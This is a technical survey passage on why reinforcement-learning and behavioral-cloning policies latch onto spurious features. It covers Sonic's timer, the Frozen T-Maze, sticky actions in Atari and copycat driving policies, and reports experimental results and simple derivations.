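Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) combined probing and editing more systematically in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. They then added the probes' weights to the activations to make the network represent a longer route than the one it would have chosen. When they edited the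 last of the three recurrent layers, the agent took the longer route in 98.8% of attempts and pushed a box along a longer route in 80.6%. With random vectors of similar size, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read these plans from individual channels in a similar network. They identified 59 channels that held planned paths. Erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 channels outside the group. The agent had trained on 10-by-10 boards, but making its path-extending weights 1.4 times as strong enabled it to solve a 40-by-40 level. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore understood the mechanism well enough to improve their agent, whereas the edits by Hilton and colleagues only made their agent worse. However,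 Taufeeque and colleagues left 21 of their network's 96 channels unexplained, and neither Sokoban team was looking for a misleading feature.

### From small networks to large ones

Much of this work depended on people inspecting channels one by one. Hilton and colleagues made their network easier to interpret by using 5 convolutional layers instead of 12, which concentrated the object features in a single layer. Larger networks spread a feature over many activations and mix several features in each activation.

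Researchers usually try to automate this work with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used them on a small agent that had to infer a hidden rule for matching shapes to buckets, and found features that corresponded to particular strategies. This evidence is correlational, like evidence from probes. In the agent that collected keys, sparse autoencoders revealed no structure beyond what the original channels had already shown.

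*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that researchers probably cannot read goals from a network at all, because many different networks can pursue the same goal. It reports that probes trained on the weights of up to 1,000 small networks failed to identify which of two tasks each network had learned. But these probes used only raw weights, while the maze and Sokoban researchers succeeded by watching activations change as the agent's situation changed. The result is a better argument against a universal goal detector than against studying a particular network.

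Probes also work on much larger models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that probes could read the positions of the agent and the goal in a grid from GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with about 20 billion parameters, most clearly from its middle layers. This does not show that the model uses those positions to choose its moves. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to robot policies that follow written instructions. It tests whether a policy uses a feature by holding that feature at a large value while the policy runs. As with the key-collecting agent, a value far outside the normal range may change behavior in ways that do not reflect how the policy usually works.

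## Backgrounds, timers and lighting: policies that respond to scenery

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog and tested them on 11 others. The character earns reward by moving right, but saliency maps highlighted things a player does not need, including the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, clouds and background textures.

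To check this, the researchers trained an agent that saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points. The game is predictable, so an agent with a fixed routine can use the timer to tell which move comes next. They then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average test score rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network design and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another, while scores typically varied by about 40 between runs. Other misleading features remained, such as clouds and textures, which also track progress because they slide backward as the character moves forward.

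### A useful part and a decorative part

Song and colleagues then built simpler tasks in which the rules stay the same and only the agent's view changes. In level θ, the observation of state s is

φ_θ(s) = h(f(s), g_θ(s))

The function f supplies the useful part, such as the positions of the character and the monsters, and is the same in every level. The function g_θ supplies the decorative part, such as the background, and differs from level to level. The function h combines them, and in the experiments it puts them side by side.

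Both parts depend on the state, so within one level the decoration can indicate the right action as well as the useful part does. It is no help in a new level, where g is different. Song and colleagues call relying on the decoration observational overfitting. They measure it by the generalization gap, the average return on the training levels minus the average over all possible levels.

### Why gradient descent keeps the decoration

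They proved that this gap arises even in a linear problem with a single step. In its smallest version, the state s is one number, the agent's distance from where it should be. The agent adds an action a, and the cost is ½(s + a)², so the right action is −s. The agent sees s and also a list of p decorative numbers, w·s, where w is a list of length 1 (in the geometric sense) that differs between levels. A linear policy gives the useful number a weight k and the decorative numbers a list of weights u. Its action is (k + u·w)s, and if s has variance 1, its average cost is

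C = ½(1 + k + u·w)²

The policy that works in every level has k = −1 and u = 0. In a single training level, however, any weights with k + u·w = −1 have zero cost. Each step of gradient descent, with step size η, changes the weights as follows:

k ← k − η(1 + k + u·w)

u ← u − η(1 + k + u·w)w

The same error drives both updates, so k and u·w always change by equal amounts. If both start at zero, both end at −½. In a new level whose w is perpendicular to the old one, the decorative weights contribute nothing, so the agent corrects only half of its distance. The loss is ½ × (½)² = 0.125, compared with zero in training.

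Initializing u randomly adds a second error. Every update to u is a multiple of w, so gradient descent never changes the component of u orthogonal to w. That component has no effect in the training level, but it produces random errors in a new level, where w points in a different direction.

With m training levels whose decorations are at right angles to one another, and initial weights with standard deviation ψ, Song and colleagues' formula for the expected test cost becomes

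(1 + m/p) / (2(m + 1)²) + (ψ²/2) · [(m + 2)/(m + 1) − m²/((m + 1)p)]

The first term remains even if all weights start at zero, and the second comes from the random start. With 1,000 decorative numbers and ψ = 1, the two terms are:

| Training levels | Test cost from a zero start | Extra cost from a random start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.00005 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

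An agent that did nothing would have a cost of 0.5. Ten levels almost eliminate the first error, but the second persists until there are about as many levels as decorative numbers. Making the initial weights a tenth as large reduces the second error a hundredfold.

### From linear control to images

In a longer linear control problem, with 100 useful and 1,000 decorative numbers by default, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of decorative numbers. Adding more linear layers to the policy reduced the gap. Stacked linear layers can compute only what a single layer can, so the improvement must come from the path that training takes. A penalty on the first layer's weights also helped, but Song and colleagues discount this result because the decorative numbers always occupied the same inputs and were easy to exclude.

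They next added decoration to standard simulated control tasks from Gym and trained PPO agents on ten levels of each. Test performance improved substantially during training in some tasks, such as balancing a pole, but not in others. Larger networks often did better on new levels, although the best way to enlarge them depended on the task.

The researchers tested image input by turning each state into a picture, half useful and half decorative. Three convolutional networks ranked in the same order on these pictures as they had in CoinRun. The researchers then showed the networks only the decorative half, so that they could succeed only by memorizing the levels. In a linear control task, the smallest network memorized 30 levels but not 50, the middle one memorized two but not five, and the largest could not memorize two. The larger networks also had more residual connections, which let signals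 skip layers, so size alone does not explain the difference.

Larger networks don't reliably solve the problem either. Song and colleagues trained 16 network designs, most of them from image classification, on 100 CoinRun levels. All scored 9 or 10 out of 10 in training but 2.5 to 6.5 on new levels. The layout also changes between CoinRun levels, so scenery accounts for only part of that gap.

### Daylight and traffic

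Traffic is usually heavy by day and light at night. Human activity, which a self-driving car cannot observe, links brightness and traffic, though neither causes the other. *Seeing is not Believing* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses this example to introduce a kind of spurious correlation in which a hidden cause affects several parts of the state. A policy that has learned the usual pattern may fail when a special event fills the roads at night.

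The standard formal model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, specifies how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. Ding and colleagues' state-confounded version adds a hidden variable c:

cₜ ~ Pᶜₜ

sⁱₜ₊₁ ~ Pⁱₜ( · | sₜ, aₜ, cₜ)

At each step, c is sampled from a fixed distribution Pᶜ and influences each variable sⁱ of the next state, such as brightness or the number of cars. The reward depends only on the state and the action. In the robust version of the problem, an adversary may replace Pᶜ with any distribution within a set distance of it, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest worst-case return.

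Earlier robust methods let the adversary disturb the outcome of each action separately. Ding and colleagues constructed a small problem in which this fails. In training, the first of two actions leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 per step for the rest of the episode, and the second leads to a state that gives none. If the hidden variable changes, the two actions' effects swap. The earlier methods account for the first action failing, but not for the second succeeding at the same time, so their policies always choose the first. After a complete change, those policies receive only the reward of 1 from the opening step. The best policy under the new definition chooses at random, and its expected reward is about half the maximum in either case. Under training conditions, an ordinary policy would receive twice as much.

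### Swapping one variable at a time

A training algorithm cannot directly perturb a cause it does not observe. Ding and colleagues' method, RSC-SAC, approximates the effect by altering the recorded states. It picks a variable i at random and searches a batch of other samples for the sample k that maximizes

(sⁱ − sⁱₖ)² / Σ_{j≠i} (sʲ − sʲₖ)²

The method copies the value of variable i from a sample that differs greatly in i but little in everything else, so a daytime scene with heavy traffic might receive the brightness of an evening scene. A learned model then predicts the next state and the reward. A penalty makes the model use few inputs, which makes it less likely to learn the correlation again. The policy trains on a mixture of real and altered data with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm.

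The researchers built four driving tasks and four robot-arm tasks, and changed the usual pattern for the shifted tests. They scaled rewards so that ordinary SAC scores 1 on each unshifted task.

| Task | Pattern in training | SAC, shifted | RSC-SAC, shifted | RSC-SAC, unshifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Heavy traffic by day, none in the evening | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Behavior | The other car always drives aggressively | 0.13 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
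| Crossing | Pedestrians cross only on green | 0.81 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| CarType | Trucks are slow, motorcycles fast | 0.63 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| Lift | Green cubes on the left, red on the right | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Stack | Cube and plate on the same side | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.04 |
| Wipe | The slant of the dirt matches the cube's side | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Door | Near doors have low handles, far doors high ones | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.98 |

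None of the six other methods tested exceeded 0.83 in any shifted task, and those that added random noise to the state sometimes did worse than plain SAC. However, the tests suit RSC-SAC because several of them recombine variables in much the same way as its training data.

The swaps can also break real causal links. Performance held up when the method altered between 20% and 70% of the data, but fell sharply above 80% in both shifted and unshifted tasks. RSC-SAC also requires a list of separate state variables (12 to 110 in these tasks), and Ding and colleagues did not test it on images.

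### Covering scenery or varying it

Masking is the easiest remedy when someone already knows what to cover, as with Sonic's scoreboard. *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026) reviews newer methods that find the mask automatically, for example with image segmentation or depth measurements. But masking cannot help when both linked features matter. A driver has to see traffic, and a robot stacking a cube on a plate has to see both objects. Similarly, Ding and colleagues found that penalizing first-layer weights in SAC improved robustness when one of the linked variables was irrelevant, but not when the task required both.

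With a larger training set, designers need to know less about which features are irrelevant. However, adding levels only breaks correlations that vary between levels, and the coin's position in CoinRun did not vary.

For *KAGE-Bench*, Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026) built a platform game in which they could change one visual property at a time without affecting the physics or the reward. They trained and tested PPO agents on 34 pairs of training and test conditions, with ten runs for each pair. An agent succeeded if it covered nearly the whole course.

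| Training background | Test background | Success in training | Success in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Random noise | 90% | 1% |
| Black | Purple | 90% | 7% |
| Red, green and blue | Purple, lime and indigo | 80% | 65% |
| One image | A different image | 94% | 85% |
| Three images | A different image | 77% | 78% |

These figures average each run's best result during training, so an agent saved at another point might do worse. Three background images were enough to close the gap, and even one helped far more than plain black. The black background never changed, so it could not have predicted reward. The failures in the first two rows therefore seem to come from unfamiliar input, whereas Sonic's timer was a spurious feature.

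Color filters did the most damage, reducing average success from 83% to 11%, while the distance agents covered fell by only about 12%. An engineer who measured only distance would have missed most of the problem. Success rate can mislead too, because an agent that always presses right and jump succeeds 59% of the time but collects heavy penalties.

### The price of altered images

Designers who cannot render new scenery can alter the training images instead. When Cherepanov and colleagues covered random patches of the training images with color, the success rate rose from 4% to 23% in tests with four added lights, and from 6% to 34% in tests with seven objects that looked like the agent. It rose only from 1% to 3% in tests with all hues rotated by 180 degrees.

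Random cropping and resizing prevented the agents from learning. The researchers suspect that these changes disrupted the on-screen distances an agent needs to time its jumps. In *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertoin and Rachelson (2022) disturb positions more gently by swapping neighboring cells in a network's last convolutional layer, and report better generalization in Procgen games. Their method assumes that a good action usually remains good if objects move slightly, which is least likely to hold where exact position matters, such as at the edge of a cliff.

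Zelezetsky and colleagues leave the image alone and add noise inside the network. They found that new scenery mostly shifts a network's activations along directions in which they already vary during training. With new backgrounds, the ten main directions accounted for 87.5% of the shift in the average. The method therefore replaces the activations z with

ẑ = z + Σᵢ pᵢ σᵢ εᵢ vᵢ

where vᵢ is one of these directions, σᵢ is the usual spread along it, εᵢ is random noise and pᵢ sets the strength. In the researchers' own test game, this raised the peak return by up to 20% over PPO, while training ran about 9% slower and used 11.5% more graphics memory. Equal noise in every direction made agents worse. The method's advantage shrank when the researchers inverted the colors or changed several visual properties at once.

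Strong alterations can also destabilize training. Park, Myung and colleagues (2026), in *VIGOR*, laid random pictures over the observations of agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. Errors in such a model accumulate as the agent plans further ahead. In two simulated control tasks, agents trained with a picture over every observation scored 48% as much under new visual conditions as agents trained with pictures over half of their observations. Agents trained with slight image shifts and no pictures scored 83% as much as that second group in these tasks, but 47% as much in two robot-arm tasks, where the test conditions were harsher.

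The full method also trains the model to make the same predictions with and without the pictures. Across seven kinds of visual change, it raised the average score in six control tasks from 599 to 778, compared with 752 for the best competing method. In four robot-arm tasks, it scored 132, while the same planner without these additions scored 40 and the best competitor scored 92. Neither Park and colleagues nor Cherepanov and colleagues deliberately linked the scenery to the right action during training, so it is unclear how well these remedies would break a link like the one between daylight and traffic. Large visual changes also remain difficult. In two robot-arm tasks, the full method's score fell from 332 under mild changes to 146 under extreme ones, and it still had trouble when the researchers rotated the camera.

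## The Frozen T-Maze: correlations created by the agent's own behavior

In CoinRun and Pong, the misleading pattern was part of the game, but an agent's own routine can also produce one. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls this policy confounding and demonstrates it in a small maze, the Frozen T-Maze.

The agent sees a green or purple signal, then walks right, where there is one goal of each color. It earns 1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal, loses 1 for reaching the other, and loses 0.1 per step. It sees its location at every step but the signal only at the start. Its input includes its last ten observations, so it can look back at the signal.

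An agent that always takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one doesn't need to remember the signal all the way to the goal. If it is on the upper path, the signal must have been green, so it can choose where to go based on its location alone.

PPO agents trained in this maze were tested in a version with ice in the middle, which pushes the agent from one path onto the other. An agent that had seen green and slid onto the lower path could no longer choose the right goal. The goals and rewards had not changed, and the agent could have crossed between the paths in training too.

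Suau and colleagues call the missing ability out-of-trajectory generalization, the ability to cope with unfamiliar routes through a familiar environment. They give the example of an office robot that fetches coffee by one corridor and makes copies in the printer room. When the corridor is blocked, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with copies. Testing it on its usual routes would not have revealed the problem.

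### What the agent can afford to forget

The formal definitions start from the state s, which here means everything the agent has observed and done so far. A state representation Φ keeps some of these variables and drops the rest. It is Markov if the variables it keeps predict the reward and the next situation as well as the full state does, for every state and action:

R(sₜ, aₜ) = R(Φ(sₜ), aₜ)

P(Φ(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ, aₜ) = P(Φ(sₜ₊₁) | Φ(sₜ), aₜ)

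A Markov representation is minimal if dropping any of its variables would break one of these equations. In the maze, the minimal representation is the initial signal and the current location.

A policy-specific, or π-Markov, representation must satisfy the equations only in the states that policy π visits and for the actions it takes there. For the agent with two fixed paths, the location alone is enough after the first step. A policy that never moves needs no variables, because every step is the same.

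Policy π confounds a representation Φ if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)

or if the same mismatch occurs in the predictions of the next situation. The left side covers only the states that the policy visits. The right side, with the do-operator, covers every state that has the same values for the variables in Φ, whether or not the policy ever visits it.

Suppose Φ contains only the location, and the agent is at the green goal. Under the habitual policy, it gets there only after a green signal, so the reward is +1. If someone places the agent there, the signal could have been either color, so the reward could be +1 or −1. If both colors are equally likely, the average is 0.

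The strength of the correlation depends on the agent's behavior. If a share p of the agent's arrivals at the green goal follow a green signal, its average reward there is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, ignoring the step penalty. In the same maze, the average reward is 0 for an agent that chooses goals at random, 0.8 for one that is right 90% of the time, and 1 for one that is always right.

The main theorem states that if a π-Markov representation uses only some of the variables in a minimal representation, then π confounds it. The proof is by contradiction. If π did not confound the smaller representation, that representation's predictions would also hold in states that π never visits, so it would be Markov for the whole environment. But a minimal representation needs all of its variables to be Markov, so the smaller one cannot be.

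The theorem shows that a shortcut of this kind always depends on the policy, but it doesn't show that a neural network will learn the shortcut. A policy-specific representation can also include variables that are useless in general, such as the timer in Sonic.

### Better, then worse

Suau and colleagues tested agents in three small grid games, using ten random seeds for each:

| Game | What the agent can ignore on its usual route | Change in the test |
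|---|---|---|
| Frozen T-Maze | The color of the signal | Ice pushes it onto the other path |
| Key2Door | Whether it has collected the key | It starts near the door, without the key |
| Diversion | Which of two rows it is in | A road sign forces it into the other row |

In Diversion, the agent can see its full position at every step, so the problem is not limited to tasks that require memory.

In all three games, PPO's test performance first rose along with its training performance, then fell as the agents settled on a route. Early in training, an agent wanders onto both paths of the T-maze after either signal, so it has to use the signal to do well, and what it learns also helps on the ice. Once it has settled on one path for each signal color, its location predicts the reward as well as the signal does. Training no longer penalizes the network for ignoring the signal, and later updates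 can overwrite what it had learned. The training return stays high because the agent keeps reaching the right goal.

To check this explanation, the researchers gave the network the same ten observations twice, changing only the color of the signal, and compared its action probabilities. After 10,000 training steps, switching the signal from green to purple changed these probabilities greatly in the top right cell of the maze. By 100,000 steps, the switch had no effect there, but its effect at the starting cell had grown. The agent had learned to use the signal to choose a path and then ignore it.

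Longer training can therefore make a policy less robust without lowering its training score. In the T-maze, this happens because the informative episodes disappear as the agent improves. For the mouse whose cheese usually lay on a dish, longer training improved robustness because levels with the cheese and dish apart kept appearing throughout training.

### Old experience and random actions

PPO is an on-policy method, so it learns only from the current policy's recent episodes. DQN is off-policy and trains on samples from a replay buffer of past experiences, so it can keep learning from its early exploration. In all three games, DQN performed optimally in both the training and test versions long after it had settled on a route.

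This protection depends on the size of the buffer, because new experiences push out the oldest ones. DQN handled the ice well with room for 100,000 experiences, but its test performance in the T-maze fell when the buffer held only 10,000. The smaller buffer also affected the other two games.

Continued exploration helped too. DQN normally stopped taking random actions after 20,000 steps. When it kept taking them 10% of the time, it could handle the ice even with the small buffer. Replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones kept test performance from falling in the Frozen T-Maze and helped in Diversion, but did not help in Key2Door.

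*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives figures for a similar version of Key2Door that suggest why. An agent that picks the best action only half the time has the key on 83.2% of its visits to the cell next to the door, and one that picks it 90% of the time has the key on 99.9%. With two possible actions, replacing 20% of a perfect agent's actions with random ones leaves it right about 90% of the time. It therefore almost never reaches the door without the key, and random actions help only if they lead to the situations that would correct the habit.

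Exploration can be unsafe outside a simulator, and too much noise in the agent's actions can change which policy is best. For example, an agent that often moves at random should not take the shortest path if that path runs along a cliff.

### Smaller updates for routine actions

PPO's failure is somewhat surprising because of how it weights its updates. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return after action a in state s, and let V be the average return the critic expects from situations that look the same to it. PPO uses the difference, A = Q − V, called the advantage. Suau proved that

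A(s, a) = (1 − P(s, a | Φ(s))) · (Q(s, a) − Q̃)

Here P is how often this combination of state and action occurs among all those with the same representation, and Q̃ is the average value of the others. As P increases, the combination's weight decreases. The table shows this for an agent that is next to the door and represents only its own location.

| Chance of taking the best action | Visits with the key | Advantage of going right with the key | Advantage of going right without it |
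|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

Without the subtraction, the weights would be 1 and 0 in every row. Each routine success would strengthen "go right" by the full amount, and a failed attempt without the key would change nothing. With advantages, a routine success barely changes the policy, while a rare failure changes it a lot. The two methods give the same update on average, but real batches are small and may contain no visits without the key.

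Most PPO implementations also normalize the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. When nearly all the advantages are tiny, normalization makes them large again. Suau suspected that this explained PPO's earlier failures, and the experiments support that explanation. Without normalization, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions of all three games, while those trained on Q did poorly in the tests. Turning normalization back on in Key2Door brought the failure back. Larger batches helped the agents trained on Q in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the T-maze.

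The agents trained on advantages also kept taking varied routes through the T-maze, while those trained on Q settled into fixed ones. Some of the benefit may therefore come from wider experience rather than the weighting. Suau used the same three games, which he and his colleagues had designed to expose the problem, so he draws no conclusions about more complex environments. The original paper also makes no claim about how common policy confounding is in realistic settings.

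### Memorized Atari games

Researchers had already seen agents depend on their own routines in Atari games. In the original Arcade Learning Environment, a game always starts in the same state, and the same actions always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore score well by repeating a memorized sequence of actions. Suau and colleagues count this as policy confounding, because under a fixed policy the past actions reveal the state of the game.

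*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) uses a program called the Brute to demonstrate the problem. The Brute records the sequences of actions it has tried and follows the best one, occasionally acting at random to look for something better. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

The paper's remedy is sticky actions. At each step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The table compares scores with and without sticky actions.

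| Game | Brute, ordinary | Brute, sticky | DQN, ordinary | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Randomizing only the start of a game is less effective, because everything after that remains predictable. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for reinforcement learning research, turned sticky actions on by default, although it reported that they typically lower scores. Sticky actions clearly expose a program that ignores the screen, but they are probably a weaker test of an agent that uses the screen and relies on the wrong feature. Small delays may leave such an agent close to its usual route, much as random actions did in Key2Door.

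### A relay race with strangers

A more direct test is to start an agent in the middle of a game that a person or another agent began. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) did this with DQN agents in Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man in which the player earns points by covering line segments. They also edited the board directly. In one example, filling in a single segment at the start cut an agent's reward by about 90%, even though the agent had one fewer segment to cover.

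Longer training raised scores in the ordinary game but slightly reduced them in the altered ones, as one would expect if agents were relying more and more on their routines. Starting each training episode with 50 random actions was the most effective change, nearly doubling the reward in games the agent took over from people and in games with edited boards.

*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023) ran a larger test, with 160 agents controlling simulated walking robots. Each agent took over partway through successful runs by independently trained agents, or "strangers," and had to keep the robot moving without letting it fall. When PPO agents took over a humanoid robot from other PPO agents, they failed 81.6% of the time, although the strangers failed only 3.9% of the time from the same states. On a four-legged robot, which is easier to balance, the failure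 rate was 3.5%.

The off-policy methods SAC and TD3 did not prevent the problem on the humanoid. SAC agents failed 38.0% of the time after taking over from other SAC agents, and TD3 agents failed 60.5% of the time after taking over from other TD3 agents. DQN's success in the three grid games therefore does not carry over to harder tasks, where old experience may cover only a small share of the possible situations.

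Suau and colleagues regard these falls as a simple form of policy confounding, but the relay test cannot confirm this. Each agent held the robot in its own posture, so an agent that took over from a stranger had to correct the stranger's posture. It may have fallen because it relied on a feature that was reliable only in its own runs, or because it had never practiced the correction. By the definitions above, the falls are capability failures, whereas the agent on the ice still walks competently to the wrong goal.

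Lan and colleagues first started some training episodes from strangers' states. With one stranger, SAC's failure rate on the humanoid rose from 38.0% to 55.7%, perhaps because the agent overfitted to that stranger. With 16, it fell to 13.2%, but training 16 extra agents takes a lot of computation. They then restarted the agent from its own old states, favoring promising ones whose estimated return was now low. This reduced the failure rate to 5.8% without adding training steps or lowering ordinary performance.

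*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) explains why visiting unusual states can also help in environments that look different from those in training. In its example, an agent must reach the center of a cross, and each of four training levels has its own background color and starting arm. If the agent takes only the shortest routes, the color perfectly predicts the right move. If it visits every arm in every level, each color appears with all four moves and no longer predicts which one is right.

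Explore-Go begins each training episode with a period of exploration, and the agent then learns the task from wherever it ends up. This improved performance on unseen levels in several benchmarks, including a first-person game and simulated control tasks. Simply adding random experiences to DQN's replay buffer helped only slightly in a four-room maze and made the agent's value estimates less accurate.

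### Handovers between language models

No experiment in a larger setting has yet isolated policy confounding as the T-maze does, but some studies of language models use similar handovers. *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) compared agents trained only to imitate demonstrations with versions also trained with reinforcement learning. One version began a task, and either the same version or the other finished it. The tasks were travel planning and household chores in a text-based simulator.

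Switching to the reinforcement-learning version for the second part helped more when that version had also done the first part. In the household tasks, most of this difference arose because that version reached solvable situations more often, rather than because it worked best in situations it had created. It was also better at finishing from identical copies of a situation. These handovers took place two actions from success, so a habit had little chance to cause problems.

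In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) interrupted 15 language models partway through problems they could solve, inserting part of each model's own reasoning about a different question. Scores on ordinary math benchmarks did not show which models could recover. The model with the highest average score, 82.6%, recovered only 33.4% of the time on a shared set of problems, while a much smaller model that averaged 59.9% recovered 98.4% of the time.

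In this study, reinforcement learning made two small models much better at recovering, whereas PPO agents in the T-maze got worse as training continued. Li and Goyal suggest that their models encountered failed attempts during training and earned rewards for recovering from them. This is consistent with the grid games, where varied experience was also important, but irrelevant text in a chain of reasoning is only loosely comparable to ice that pushes an agent onto another path.

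## Driving and robot policies that copy their own last action

In imitation learning, a program learns from recordings of an expert instead of from rewards. The simplest method, behavioral cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning to train a network to predict the expert's action from each observation. The trained network is a policy like those in the earlier sections, and engineers often refine it later with reinforcement learning. Cloning is popular for cars and robot arms because trial and error is slow and can break things, so studies of it also provide evidence from physical machines.

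A cloned policy's training score is its agreement with the expert, and this score can mislead in the same way as a return.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets images of the view through the windshield and of the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard covered. The first network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until the car is already braking. This error is called causal confusion, which means mistaking something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. The second network has to learn from the road, and it drives well.

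The driving example is a thought experiment, but the researchers reproduced the effect in five simulated tasks: a car that has to rock its way out of a valley (MountainCar), a one-legged robot (Hopper) and three Atari games. Some policies also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the policies predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, and some never did. In Pong, the extra input reduced the error on held-out recordings but also lowered the score in play.

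De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues, who had trained two policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Only one received the car's recent positions as input.

| Input | Held-out error (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

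The collision counts varied widely, but the policy with the worse held-out error did better on every driving measure. An engineer choosing between the two policies on recorded data would have picked the one that drove worse.

### Searching for the real causes

Covering the dashboard works only if the designer knows about the light. De Haan and colleagues tried to identify automatically which inputs cause the expert's actions. Each input may or may not be a cause, so n inputs allow 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. MountainCar with its extra input has 3 inputs and therefore 8 possible sets, while the 30 numbers they used to describe a frame of Pong allow about a billion.

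Statistics on the recordings could not show which inputs caused the expert's actions. In MountainCar, the expert's previous action carried 0.65 bits of information about the next one, while the two real causes carried 0.38 and 0.71. Once the researchers accounted for the preceding state and action, all three carried almost no information, because the preceding state and action largely determine them.

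They therefore trained one network that can act on any combination of inputs. A list G of zeros and ones switches inputs off, and training draws G at random each time, so the network learns a policy for every G. The search then repeats three steps:

1. Choose a G, run its policy for an episode and record the return.
2. Use linear regression to estimate how much each input adds to the return.
3. Choose the next G so that helpful inputs are more likely to be on.

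This method adds a small amount of reinforcement learning to imitation. In MountainCar and Hopper, it found the correct inputs within tens of episodes and recovered most of the lost performance. In Pong, it did as well as cloning from the same compressed images without the number on the screen. Asking the expert what to do in selected situations also helped in MountainCar and Hopper, but not in the Atari games.

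The method needs inputs that separate causes from everything else. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs together, the return after 30 episodes was −145, compared with −137 for the unmixed inputs. They also added the misleading input themselves and left realistic driving to future work.

### Right 95% of the time

Designers give a policy several recent frames because a single camera image does not show how fast anything is moving. But two successive frames also reveal what the driver just did, even if the previous action is not a separate input. Since drivers mostly keep doing the same thing, the policy can learn to copy that action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting failure the copycat problem.

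Suppose the expert repeats the last action in 95% of steps. A policy that always repeats it agrees with the expert 95% of the time. Compare it with a policy that responds to the road but makes random errors in 8% of steps:

| Policy | Agreement overall | Agreement when the expert changes action |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the last action | 95% | 0% |
| Responds to the road | 92% | 92% |

A policy that copies the last action scores well on held-out recordings because each recording supplies the expert's last action. In a recording of a car that waits at a red light and then drives off, the policy makes only one mistake, at the moment the driver responds to the green light. On the road, the policy copies its own last action instead, so if the car starts with the brake on, the policy will never release it.

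Wen and colleagues looked for copying in trained policies by cloning experts in six simulated robot tasks, then training another network to predict each action from the nine before it. The clones' actions were more predictable than the experts' in all six tasks. For a humanoid, the prediction error was 0.693 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone. The clones that were most predictable relative to their experts tended to earn the least reward. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. Predictability alone is weak evidence of copying, since a clone may move more smoothly than its expert, but the falls suggest that something was wrong with the clones.

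A policy can similarly learn to rely on the car's current speed. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) calls this the inertia problem. If a driver waits 30 seconds at a light and the data is recorded ten times a second, the recording has about 300 frames of waiting and one of starting. Low speed therefore predicts "don't accelerate" almost perfectly, and the cloned policy stops too often and has trouble starting again.

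Codevilla and colleagues tested policies in CARLA, a driving simulator, and counted episodes in which the car ran out of time after at least eight seconds without using the throttle. The share of these failures rose with the amount of training data. They compared 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. The extra hours mostly added more routine driving.

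To fix this, they trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would learn visual cues about motion. In a new town with new weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still got stuck.

### Freezing the past

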